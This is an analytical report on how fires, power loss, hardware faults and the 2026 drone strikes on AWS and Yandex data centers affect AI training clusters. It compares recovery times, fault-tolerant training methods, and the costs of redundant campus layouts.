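A damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes such faults at Meta. Numerical errors interrupted one job 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Some of the investigations took days. Putting thousands of smoke-damaged servers back into one training run without careful tests could easily waste more time than it saved.

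At 18 trays per rack, the hypothetical hall has 9,000 servers, so crews that cleaned and tested 100 a day would need three months. Meduza gives a roughly similar estimate, of months, for Yandex's supercomputers. Cleaning would usually be worth the effort, since each tray accounts for about $400,000 of the rack's price. But the manufacturer might refuse to honor the warranty on cleaned equipment, and an insurer might prefer to write the equipment off.

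### Sudden power loss

An abrupt power cut usually does chips no lasting harm. Their working memory loses its contents, but the circuits are designed to be switched off. A chip without power stops producing heat, so it cools down even if the pumps stop too. Most data-center flash drives have capacitors that hold enough energy to finish writing, and hard drives use the momentum of their spinning disks to park their heads.

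A few machines will not come back on. Parts that were already close to failing often fail when they cool and warm up again, and a surge when power returns can damage power supplies. If 1 percent of the hall's servers failed to restart, technicians would have 90 to repair, but the other 8,910 could run in the meantime.

### The Daejeon fire

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out in a data center that South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS), a government agency, runs in Daejeon. It started while 13 workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room. Firefighters contained it after 10 hours but needed nearly 22 to put it out, according to The Korea Times (2025).

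A lithium-ion cell that short-circuits can heat up until its contents break down, release flammable gas and set off the cells next to it. The cells keep heating themselves even after the flames are smothered, so firefighters have to cool them for a long time. All 384 batteries in the uninterruptible power supply, which was meant to protect the servers, burned and destroyed many of the servers because they were in the same room.

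State auditors concluded in September 2026 that mistakes had made the loss worse. They found illegal electrical work by an unregistered firm, a poor first response and poor backups (김, 2026, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*).

The fire directly damaged 96 government computer systems. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* reports that staff shut down another 551 as a precaution. Officials later raised the total from 647 to 709. The table shows the systems' recovery, based on the newspaper's later reports: *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*, an October 31 update, *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed* and *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*.

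| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Share of the 709 systems restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 9 | 13 | 27% |
| October 17 | 21 | 50% |
| October 31 | 35 | 89%, including all 40 top-priority systems |
| November 14 | 49 | 98% |
| December 30 | 95 | 100% |

Air conditioning and humidity control were working again within two days, but almost three-quarters of the systems were still down after 13 days. Most of those had not burned. Soot probably caused some of the delay, and some systems could not run until others they depended on were restored. The last 13 systems had moved to a center in Daegu.

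An AI hall's software would probably be easier to restore than Daejeon's. Daejeon's staff had to restore hundreds of different systems, each with its own software and data, whereas an AI hall has thousands of nearly identical servers running a few large jobs. However, the burned hardware would probably be much harder to replace.

The worst loss was data, because the fire destroyed G-Drive, a storage service for officials that had no backup. It held 858 terabytes of work files, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. Bernstein's breakdown priced 2,000 terabytes of storage at about $20,000, so the drives for a second copy would have cost little, although a full backup service costs more. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a second site ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

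The South Korean government has since moved batteries out of the server rooms. It plans to set up disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and expects to close the Daejeon center in 2030, according to *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (한, 2026). AI companies that put small batteries inside their racks accept some of the risk that South Korea is trying to remove.

### How the cluster network works

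Each rack has its own internal network, fast enough for software to treat its 72 accelerators almost as one large chip. The cluster network joins the racks. In the Meta design that Salpekar and colleagues describe, one layer of switches connects the accelerators in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. The third layer also links each building directly to every other, so losing one building does not cut the others off from each other.

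Communication gets slower with distance. At Meta, the delay between chips in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as long as between chips in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. The links between zones and buildings also have less capacity, and could carry only about 36 percent of the data if every chip sent it across them at full speed.

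Engineers therefore keep the chips that communicate most close together. *SPARe* (2026) explains the usual arrangement. The cluster holds N complete copies of the model, called replicas, and each replica is spread over M accelerators. At every step, replica number i processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient gᵢ, a list of how much to adjust each of the model's numbers. The network then averages the gradients:

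g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every replica makes the same adjustment, so they all stay identical. If one accelerator drops out, its replica cannot finish its gradient, so the average is never complete. A broken link can have the same effect. With standard software, the whole job then stops, and every accelerator, including those still working, has to reload the last checkpoint and reconnect.

### From Llama 3 to 100,000 chips

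Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run provides the best-known record of how often large training jobs are interrupted. Meta trained the largest version of the model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 accelerators. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. About 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The job still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training because software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

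Interruptions fell from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in the Llama 3 run to 2.3 in a later Meta job with about 32,000 accelerators, and effective training time rose to 95 to 97 percent. Memory was the most common cause of the 678 interruptions. Only 2 came from the cooling system, and 36 came from network switches or cables.

Larger clusters made the problem worse again. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job with 100,000 accelerators fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart. That gives

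effective training time = (18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44 percent

before counting the work lost since the last checkpoint. Scaling up the interruption rate from the 32,000-accelerator job would predict a failure only every 50 minutes, assuming eight accelerators per server, so failures rose much faster than the size of the cluster. Newer hardware may have been less reliable at first.

Meta's solution lets the other replicas continue when one fails. The failed replica gets replacement chips and copies the current state of the model from a healthy one. For one step it contributes a gradient of zero, which synchronizes it with the others without making them wait. In a test with 98,000 accelerators, the pause after each failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, which raised effective training time to 80 percent. The researchers found no significant effect on model quality, but they tested that with only 256 accelerators.

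*ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that keeps training after a failure without returning to a checkpoint. *SPARe* adds redundant work to the replicas and, in simulations of a 600,000-accelerator cluster, improves training time by 40 to 50 percent. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight recovery methods, including some that continue with fewer chips, but tests them on only eight accelerators. Given these results, large jobs will probably become better at tolerating faults, though only Meta's test approaches the size of a gigawatt campus.

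### Losing a whole building

A routine fault takes out one server, and the operator keeps a few spares running to replace it. If a building with 36,000 accelerators is lost, the operator is unlikely to have enough spares to replace it, so the job can continue only on a smaller cluster.

Meta uses 10 to 20 replicas and keeps each one within a single building. A campus with ten equal halls and one replica in each could lose a hall and keep training at about 90 percent of its former speed. If each replica instead spanned all ten halls, losing one hall would stop every replica, and engineers would have to rearrange the model on the remaining chips. That is usually possible if the chips have enough memory, but it could take days without preparation.

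For the job to continue in the other halls, the lost building must also not have held the only copy of something essential, such as the job's control software or checkpoint storage. Routine faults are a poor test of this because a job can recover from hundreds of server failures without ever having to run without a whole building's equipment.

### Training across several campuses

Companies already train some models at more than one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centers at once. Later that year, Microsoft described a dedicated fiber network that links AI sites in different states so they can work on the same job. Meta's 98,000-accelerator test covered several buildings, but they were close together.

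The delay over long distances is manageable. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, while a training step at Meta takes about 20 seconds. Capacity is the harder requirement. One of Meta's models has 2 trillion parameters. If each number in its gradient takes two bytes, two sites would have to send each other

2,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes

at every step. Over 20 seconds that is 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. A single modern pair of long-distance fibers can carry more than that, so a large company with its own network could do it, but an ordinary internet connection would be far too slow.

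Sites can also communicate less often. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains alone for many steps before combining its changes with the others'. Exchanging data every 100 steps would cut the average traffic to 16 gigabits a second. Researchers have used this approach to train models across continents, but the published examples are much smaller than the leading models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, is easier to spread across sites because much of the computing goes into the practice attempts, and the chips that produce them need an updated copy of the model only occasionally.

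A company that already trains across two equal campuses could lose one and continue training at about half speed. A company that has never done so would first need to free up enough chips elsewhere, and might have to stop serving customers to get them.

### Hardware, data and model weights

A fire that destroys a hall's hardware does not necessarily destroy the model that was training there, because copies of the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can be kept at another site. At two bytes each, 2 trillion weights take up 4 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy in about five minutes. A full checkpoint also includes the running averages that guide training and might come to 28 terabytes, which would take about 37 minutes on the same link.

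Meta normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If the company sent one to another campus every hour, it would lose less than two hours of training if the whole site were destroyed, but finding enough other chips would take months.

The weights of a model already in use are even safer, because companies run copies at many sites to serve their customers. But each additional copy gives spies and hackers another chance to steal the model.

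Training data, customer records and research results can be harder to protect than the weights because they can be much larger and they change constantly. A company can download or buy some training data again, but it cannot recreate a customer's only copy of a file. Much of the data at an AI campus may also exist elsewhere, but as in Daejeon, that depends on decisions its owners made before the fire.

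## What strikes on data centers in 2026 damaged

Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in Russia in October. Amazon's customers and Yandex restored most of the lost services by moving them to undamaged sites. Repairs have taken much longer, and some customers permanently lost their data.

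### Amazon's data centers in the UAE

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into 39 regions worldwide. Each region has at least three availability zones (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A zone is a group of data centers far enough from the others that one accident should not stop every zone, but no more than 100 kilometers away. Customers can run their software in one zone or pay more to spread it over several.

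The first UAE outage began on March 1. AWS reported that objects had struck a data center in zone 2 and started a fire. According to its notice, quoted by 404 Media, the fire department shut off the incoming power and the generators while it fought the fire, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Firefighters do this because spraying water on live equipment can electrocute them. More generators would not have helped, because the same shutdown cut both grid and backup power.

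Two days later AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities. It reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting across the UAE and Bahrain. It did not say which buildings had which damage.

On March 3, zones 2 and 3 were badly impaired, while zone 1 was working normally except for some services that depended on the other two. Customers had trouble with rented servers, storage, databases and the web page for managing them. The National (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the affected services. Chan considered the disruption limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had spread worldwide.

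AWS began restoring service before the buildings were repaired. According to its status posts, archived by Pingoru, it updated the storage system to run on the equipment still working and routed network traffic away from the damaged sites. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reports that storage soon improved for new data, but customers still could not reliably retrieve data they had stored earlier.

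That pattern fits the way large storage systems usually work. They cut each file into pieces and add spare ones, so that any sufficiently large subset can rebuild it. Suppose a system makes nine pieces, any six of which are enough, and puts three in each of three zones. The number of pieces it can still reach is

3 × (zones working)

With one zone down, six pieces remain and the file opens normally, but with two down, only three remain and the file does not open, even if every drive is intact. New files can still be opened, because the system can write all their pieces to the working zone. When power returns to a second zone, the old files open again unless the drives there are ruined.

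### Amazon's data centers in Bahrain

In Bahrain, a drone came down near an AWS facility and damaged it. AWS first reported errors early on March 2 and about an hour later attributed them to a local power problem in one zone. That afternoon, it forecast that recovery would take at least a day. Crews had to repair the building and its cooling and power systems, and AWS had to coordinate with local authorities and make sure the site was safe for its staff.

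The other Bahrain zones kept working at first, and AWS advised customers to start replacement servers there or in another region. On March 3 power was still out, and AWS switched from public updates to private notices for affected customers. Much of the public information about the following weeks therefore comes from other companies.

One affected AWS customer was Kong, a software company that ran part of its service in the Bahrain region. Its status page, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), reported on March 23 that errors were rising and customers were running on fewer zones than usual. By April 2 the service was down, and Kong could not estimate when it would return.

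Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reported on March 25 that drone activity had disrupted AWS's Bahrain region for a second time, though nobody had confirmed a direct hit. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, writes that the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. The region most likely weakened in late March and failed at the beginning of April.

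### From a day's delay to permanent loss

AWS's expectations worsened for half a year. The table shows days since the first UAE outage. The April 30 update comes from Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days | AWS's public position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2 | 1 | Bahrain will need at least a day |
| March 3 | 2 | Recovery in both countries will be prolonged |
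| April 30 | 60 | Neither region can support customers' applications, and repairs will take months more |
| September 15 | 198 | All data held only in Bahrain, or only in UAE zone 2, is beyond recovery |

Pingoru's archive lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days. Nine days later, AWS wrote that the region still could not support its customers' applications. The April 21 date probably reflects when AWS closed its public notice, so anyone who measured recovery times from status pages would have counted the region as recovered too early.

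The UAE's zone 1 was working normally on March 3, but in September AWS listed it among the zones it was still trying to restore. It may have been damaged later, or it may have depended on the other two zones more than AWS first thought.

According to the September notices, customers in the UAE permanently lost what they had kept only in zone 2. This would include virtual disks, which AWS stores in a single zone unless the customer saves a copy elsewhere. In Bahrain, customers lost everything they had kept only in that region, including data that AWS had spread across zones for safety. AWS said the damage to several zones exceeded what its redundancy was designed to withstand.

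The permanent data losses suggest physical damage to storage equipment or to the systems needed to read it, because a power cut does not erase a drive. Some of that damage may have happened after the strikes, since corrosion would have spread quickly in a wet building without air conditioning during a Gulf summer.

Most customers had moved long before September. AWS wrote that they had restarted in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A bank that restarted in Europe after a week, for example, would have had a one-week outage, even though the data center it had used was still closed in September. Amazon also lost revenue because it did not charge customers for the two regions during the outage, at least through the spring.

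In September, AWS was replacing the damaged UAE infrastructure and promised an update within months. It plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, almost a year after the first strike. The threat of further strikes may be adding to the delay, since a company has little reason to install new servers in a building that could be hit again. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned in mid-October that data centers would be targets again if fighting resumed.

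### Yandex's data centers in Russia

Yandex runs Russia's largest search engine, along with taxis, food delivery, payments, email and a cloud business. Ukrainian drones hit its data center at Sasovo on the night of October 7–8, the one at Kaluga the following night, and one in the Vladimir region on the night of October 10–11. The Sasovo and Vladimir data centers shut down entirely, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Kaluga, Yandex's largest site, apparently kept at least part of its capacity. Yandex later cited "critical damage to equipment" but did not say how much came from fire, water or lost power.

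The strikes interrupted most of Yandex's consumer services, and Russians could not call a taxi, pay, order food or check their email. Banks, shops, news sites and government agencies that rented Yandex's servers also had outages. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) also lists car-sharing, maps and streaming among the interrupted services.

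Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data center. BBC News Russian, cited by Meduza, reported that the company regularly held drills in which it shut down one of its six sites and moved the work to the other five. If the six were equal, it could pass such a drill only by keeping their combined load below

5 / 6 ≈ 83 percent

of total capacity. With two sites gone, four-sixths of the capacity remains, which is enough for at most

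(4/6) / (5/6) = 80 percent

of that load. If Kaluga then ran at half its capacity, the share would fall to 70 percent. The real sites differ in size and Yandex may have had more to spare, but the example shows how a company that had practiced for one loss could run short after three strikes in four nights.

After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex told customers to arrange backup servers with its competitors. It also changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it would not be liable.

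AWS's UAE region was less able to absorb the loss of two zones. If three equal zones have just enough capacity to cope with losing one, they carry two zones' worth of work, so a single surviving zone can handle only half of it. AWS does not publish its spare capacity, but this limit may help explain why it urged customers to leave the region while Yandex tried to restore services with what it had left. Yandex also had no comparable foreign network to send its customers to.

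### Yandex's recovery

Yandex restored its main services in about three weeks. The table counts days from the strike on Sasovo. All the figures originally come from Yandex, as reported in EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026), CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026), Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026), Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) and Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

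| Date in 2026 | Days | What Yandex reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 26 | 18 | Three supercomputers moved to safer sites but not yet running |
| October 28 | 20 | 96% of data on Yandex Disk accessible |
| October 29 | 21 | Key functions of all services restored |
| November 10 | 33 | 97.16% of customer data in Yandex Cloud accessible, the rest lost |
| November 19 | 42 | 99.55% of data on Yandex Disk accessible |
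| December 2 | 55 | Access to 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk restored |

"Key functions" was a fairly loose term. Engineers were still working to restore everything on November 10, according to The Moscow Times. On November 19, Yandex was announcing the return of features such as automatic photo uploads and video playback on Yandex Disk, its online file storage.

The figures for Yandex Disk show that customers can lose access to data for weeks without losing the data itself. On October 28, customers could not open 4 percent of their data. By December 2, this had fallen to about 0.01 percent of their files. Yandex had told them not to assume that a file was lost because it would not open, and nearly all the files turned out not to be lost.

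Yandex Cloud, which rents servers and storage to other companies, fared worse. Its customers lost 2.84 percent of their data, which could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza. That would be more than a hundred times as much as the Daejeon fire destroyed on the South Korean government's G-Drive. Yandex blamed the losses on ruined equipment and on customers who had kept no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

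Even so, the loss was small for a company that had two of its six data centers completely shut down. Many of the drives in the closed buildings must have survived, or Yandex must have had copies of the data elsewhere, and probably both were true. It is less clear how many servers survived, because a company can lose a whole building of them and still recover its data from copies.

The buildings will take longer to restore than the services. According to Meduza, experts interviewed by Kommersant estimated in October that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. That would be until about April 2027. Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* reports that deliveries alone could take up to half a year. Sanctions make some of this equipment harder for Yandex to buy than for an American company, so these estimates may overstate the wait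 elsewhere. Yandex withdrew its annual revenue forecast in late October, when its main services were already running again.

### Whether smoke damaged the supercomputers

Sasovo housed two of Yandex's supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed the third, Galushkin. Yandex uses them to train its language models, so they are the closest thing in the 2026 strikes to the equipment of an AI campus. But they are small by current standards. When Yandex announced them in 2021, they had just under 4,000 Nvidia accelerators in total, less than 1 percent of the number on the hypothetical gigawatt campus.

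The condition of these machines is disputed. Four specialists told the science publication T-invariant, in an article that Meduza republished on October 15, that they were convinced the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They reasoned that the drones had started fires and that the outside-air cooling could have drawn smoke onto boards the flames had not reached. According to the article, all three supercomputers were probably seriously damaged.

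The specialists inferred this from the design of the buildings and noted that much depended on the condition of the air filters. Yandex had begun adding better-protected liquid cooling that summer, but the specialists doubted that it had finished at every site.

On October 26 Yandex announced that none of the three machines was damaged. It had moved them to safer sites and would resume training language models on them once they were running again. Unlike the specialists, Yandex had access to the equipment, but it also had investors and customers to reassure. "Undamaged" could also describe a machine that needed cleaning or a few new parts. Yandex's decision to move the machines is some evidence that most of the hardware survived, but sustained operation at their former speed would be much stronger evidence.

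If Yandex is right, the strikes stopped all three supercomputers for at least 15 days without harming them. If the specialists are right, the outage could last far longer, because Yandex cannot easily replace its American-designed A100 chips, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

Moving the machines was practical because there were only about 470 servers. A gigawatt campus has thousands of liquid-cooled racks. Its owner could perhaps fit some of them into a campus still under construction, but not all of them within weeks.

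### Ukrainian data centers and the number of attacks

The Council on Foreign Relations describes the strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's data centers. In late September Meduza reported that Russia was continuing those attacks and calling them a "mandatory digital detox." Ukraine has good reason not to publish details of the damage, since they would help Russia judge what its strikes had achieved. The Ukrainian cases are good evidence that both sides now treat data centers as targets, but they provide little evidence about repair times.

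In the week after the Yandex attacks, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Damage to an unfinished data center delays future capacity but doesn't disconnect any customers.

NBC News had counted at least 27 attacks on data centers by October 17. This is a poor measure of damage because it counts attacks whether or not they put a data center out of service. A simple count would give the strike on Sberbank's unfinished building the same weight as the one that closed Sasovo. The true number of attacks may also be higher, because companies and governments at war do not announce every hit.

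### Comparing the cases

| | AWS, UAE | AWS, Bahrain | Yandex, Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites affected | Two facilities directly hit in March | One facility damaged by a nearby drone in March, a second zone disrupted later | Three of six data centers hit in October |
| Power | Disrupted, with grid supply and generators shut off during a fire | Out in one zone from March 2 | Two sites shut down entirely, cause not published |
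| Cooling | Condition not published | Needed repair | Smoke may have entered with outside air (specialists' inference) |
| Halls | Structural damage, possibly water damage | Physical damage, possibly water damage | "Critical damage to equipment," but supercomputers intact, according to Yandex |
| Data | Permanent loss in one zone | Permanent loss across the region | 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost |
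| Service | Most customers moved to other regions | Most customers moved to other regions | Key functions restored in 21 days |
| Site recovery | Incomplete after 198 days | Next update due in early 2027 | About six months to replace equipment, according to experts |

In all three cases, the systems failed together. When a fire damages a hall, firefighters cut its power, which stops the cooling, and their water wets the equipment it reaches. An estimate based on each system separately, such as the 20 to 43 weeks for a new chiller, would leave out the time needed to make the building safe and find out which equipment still works.

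Yandex restored its services much faster than AWS restored its Gulf regions because it could move work into three untouched data centers. The faster recovery does not show that Yandex's buildings were less damaged or easier to repair. AWS also had plenty of undamaged capacity, but in other countries, so its customers recovered while the two regions stayed offline. The equivalent for a gigawatt campus would be moving a training run to another campus, which would require far more spare chips than moving the workload of a bank or taxi service.

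The cloud work at AWS and Yandex also consisted of many separate jobs that did not depend on one enormous machine. An operator can restart the most important jobs first on whatever servers are available, so with half its former capacity it might restore nearly all its essential services. An AI company that lost half its chips would train its largest model about half as fast, however it set its priorities.

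These cases also don't show how long the slowest repairs would take. AWS and Yandex, whose sites are far smaller than a gigawatt campus, blamed damaged buildings, lost power and ruined equipment in general terms. Neither reported waiting for large grid transformers. A gigawatt campus could therefore take longer to restore than AWS's UAE region if it lost its transformers, or much less time if its halls were intact and it had a spare transformer.

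Almost everyone who describes the damage has a reason to understate or exaggerate it. AWS and Yandex want to keep their customers, and both have reported percentages and zones but not how many servers they lost. The attackers want to show that their strikes worked. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit Amazon because of the company's support for the US military, according to Haranas. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that the strikes on Yandex had reduced bot activity on social media, which others soon disputed.

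The companies' admissions are more credible than their reassurances because they go against the companies' own interests. AWS gained nothing by telling customers that their data in Bahrain was gone, nor did Yandex by admitting that it had lost 2.84 percent of its cloud data. Statements that no outsider has been able to check, such as Yandex's claim that the supercomputers were unharmed, deserve more caution.

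## How layout, redundancy and spares limit the loss

Two campuses with the same equipment can lose very different amounts of computing capacity to the same event. Damage to a substation or cooling plant that every hall depends on stops all the chips, but most halls can keep running if they have separate supplies. A duplicate helps much less when it stands beside the original, because the same event will often disable both.

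### Why two supplies can fail together

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate the risk that units will fail together. In this model, according to ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once, such as heat, contamination or poor maintenance, and the rest occur independently. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* reports that the nuclear industry led the development of such methods and had its first guideline in 1975.

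Suppose a campus has two power supplies, either of which can carry the whole load, and each is unavailable a fraction q of the time. If shared failures take as long to repair as the others, both supplies are down for a fraction

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

of the time. With q = 0.1 percent and β = 5 percent, that is

0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 51 in a million

If the failures were fully independent, the chance of a total outage would be one in a million. A shared cause behind one failure in twenty makes a total outage about fifty times as likely.

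| Supplies | Share of failures with a common cause | Time with no supply, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | – | 8.8 hours |
| Two | None | 32 seconds |
| Two | 5% | 27 minutes |
| Three | 5% | 26 minutes |
| Two | 1% | 6 minutes |

Adding a third supply reduces downtime by less than a minute a year, because a shared cause disables it too. Reducing the fraction of failures with a shared cause from 5 percent to 1 percent saves about 21 minutes a year. An owner who can afford only one improvement will usually gain more by separating the two existing supplies.

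The model understates the risk in war. Engineers estimate β from maintenance records, which include worn bearings and human errors but hardly any attacks. An attacker also has a reason to damage backup equipment, and may strike again during repairs. If, purely for illustration, each year brought a 1 percent chance of an attack that disabled both supplies for six months, the expected loss would be 44 hours a year, about 100 times the 27 minutes in the table. Nobody knows the real probability, but even a small one would add more expected downtime than all the ordinary breakdowns.

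### The Yandex outage of March 2025

Redundant power lines can fail together if they share a substation. This happened to Yandex on March 30, 2025, a year and a half before Ukrainian drones hit three of its sites. Two independent lines connected one of its data centers to the grid, and either could carry the full load, but both came from the same upstream substation. A fault there cut off both lines from 12:25 to 15:30, according to Data Center Dynamics.

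Diesel generators kept the network control centers and security systems running, but not the cloud services. The site housed one of Yandex Cloud's three zones, and customers whose software ran only there had no service until the zone recovered. Some customers who had spread their software over several zones also had problems. Yandex moved what work it could to its other data centers.

The power was off for about three hours, but Yandex needed almost seven more to restore its main services, and the zone was not fully working until around midnight. The company said that after a failure affecting several systems, engineers have to make sure that switching each one back on does not make things worse. Nebius, an AI cloud company that used to be part of Yandex, describes a similar incident in its *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). A brief power fault restarted many servers at once, and problems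 in the computing and storage systems delayed full recovery.

Yandex called the outage unprecedented. The data center had run for 15 years without one, and the substation had not had a fault on that scale since it opened in 1960. That record is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because even if such faults happened at random once every 22 years on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 65 years. Yandex would have learned more from a diagram that traced its power supply far enough upstream.

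Afterwards, Yandex added double failures to its regular drills and promised to speed up restarts from a complete shutdown. These measures shorten an outage but don't give the site a second source of power.

### Comparing layouts

The Council on Foreign Relations says data centers are vulnerable because they are large, immobile and tightly integrated. An owner can make a campus less tightly integrated and can partly offset its size by dividing it into parts.

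A hypothetical gigawatt campus with ten blocks of 100 megawatts could have one shared cooling plant or a separate plant for each block. The shared plant copes better with ordinary breakdowns. If each chiller is out of service 1 percent of the time, a shared plant with 340 chillers plus ten spares is short of cooling about 0.1 percent of the time. Ten separate plants, each with 34 chillers plus two spares, need 20 spares in total, and each plant is still short about 0.6 percent of the time. But a fire that closes a cooling plant stops the whole campus if the plant is shared, and only a tenth of it if each block has its own.

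Designers can keep blocks largely separate and still let them share some capacity by linking neighboring blocks with pipes and cables that stay disconnected until needed. Those links cost money, and connecting them carelessly can spread a fault from one block to the next. Blocks that share control software can also fail together, even if their equipment is separate.

Grid connections follow a simple rule. If k substations share the load equally and the campus must keep full power after losing any one of them, their total capacity has to be

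k / (k − 1) × the load

To carry a 1,000-megawatt load after losing any one substation, a campus needs 2,000 megawatts of total capacity if it has two substations, 1,500 if it has three, and 1,250 if it has five. With 300-megawatt transformers, two substations need eight transformers in total and three need six. However, each extra substation takes several hectares and needs its own transmission line, which soon cancels out the saving on transformers.

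A cheaper option is to split the campus's four existing transformers between two substations. Losing either substation would then leave the campus with 600 megawatts instead of none. The extra site and a 30-kilometer line might cost $100 million to $200 million, less than half a percent of the price of the campus. The delay could be a bigger obstacle than the cost, since new grid work often takes 5 to 10 years, but the campus can open on its first connection and add the second later. The two lines also have to connect to different places on the grid, as Yandex found.

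Spreading the buildings out protects them from fires, floods and smoke that affect only part of the site. If each block had a square kilometer to itself, the campus would cover about 10 square kilometers instead of perhaps one. The extra land would cost $45 million for farmland at $20,000 an acre, or $2.2 billion at $1 million an acre near a city with many data centers. If each block were a kilometer farther from the substation, the campus would need about 40 kilometers of additional 35,000-volt circuits, costing some $40 million at an assumed $1 million per kilometer.

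The added delay, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, would hardly matter. Security is a more serious drawback, since a larger site needs a longer fence and more air defenses.

With several campuses, no single event is likely to stop everything, and a company that already trains across campuses can continue at reduced speed. Dividing a gigawatt among five sites adds grid connections, staff and long-distance fiber, which might cost a few hundred million dollars. Keeping a full gigawatt running after the loss of any one site would also require spare chips and the capacity to run them. Each of the five sites would have to be 250 megawatts, which means 25 percent more of everything, or about $10 billion by the rule above.

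The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that a fully fault-tolerant (2N) data center duplicates the AI hardware as well as the power and cooling. For a gigawatt campus, that would cost another $41 billion. The think tank puts availability in the data-center market at about 1 percent, so a company that had not paid for spare capacity would struggle to rent it after an attack.

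| Change | Capacity lost if one part fails | Land | Cable and lines | Added delay between chips | Rough extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cooling plant to ten | From 100% to 10% | A little more | Little change | None | Ten more spare chillers, plus separate pumps and controls |
| One substation to two, with the same four transformers | From 100% to 40% | Several hectares | A second transmission line | None | $100 million to $200 million |
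| Compact to spread out | Less from local fires and floods, but no change if the supplies stay shared | About 9 km² | About 40 km of circuits | About 5 microseconds per km | $85 million to $2.2 billion |
| One campus to five, no spare chips | From 100% to 20% | Similar in total | Five grid connections and long-distance fiber | Up to several milliseconds | A few hundred million dollars |
| One campus to five, with spare chips | From 100% to none | About 25% more | As above | As above | About $10 billion |

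Separating the support systems costs little compared with the campus as a whole, but spare chips are expensive. An owner who can accept a temporary loss of capacity can therefore skip the spare chips and still get most of the protection for a small part of the price.

### The UAE's reconsideration

The UAE may be making this choice for its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The campus, announced in 2025, has a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers). In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising the plan because of the war with Iran (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

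No one had announced a redesign at that point. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Construction of the first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

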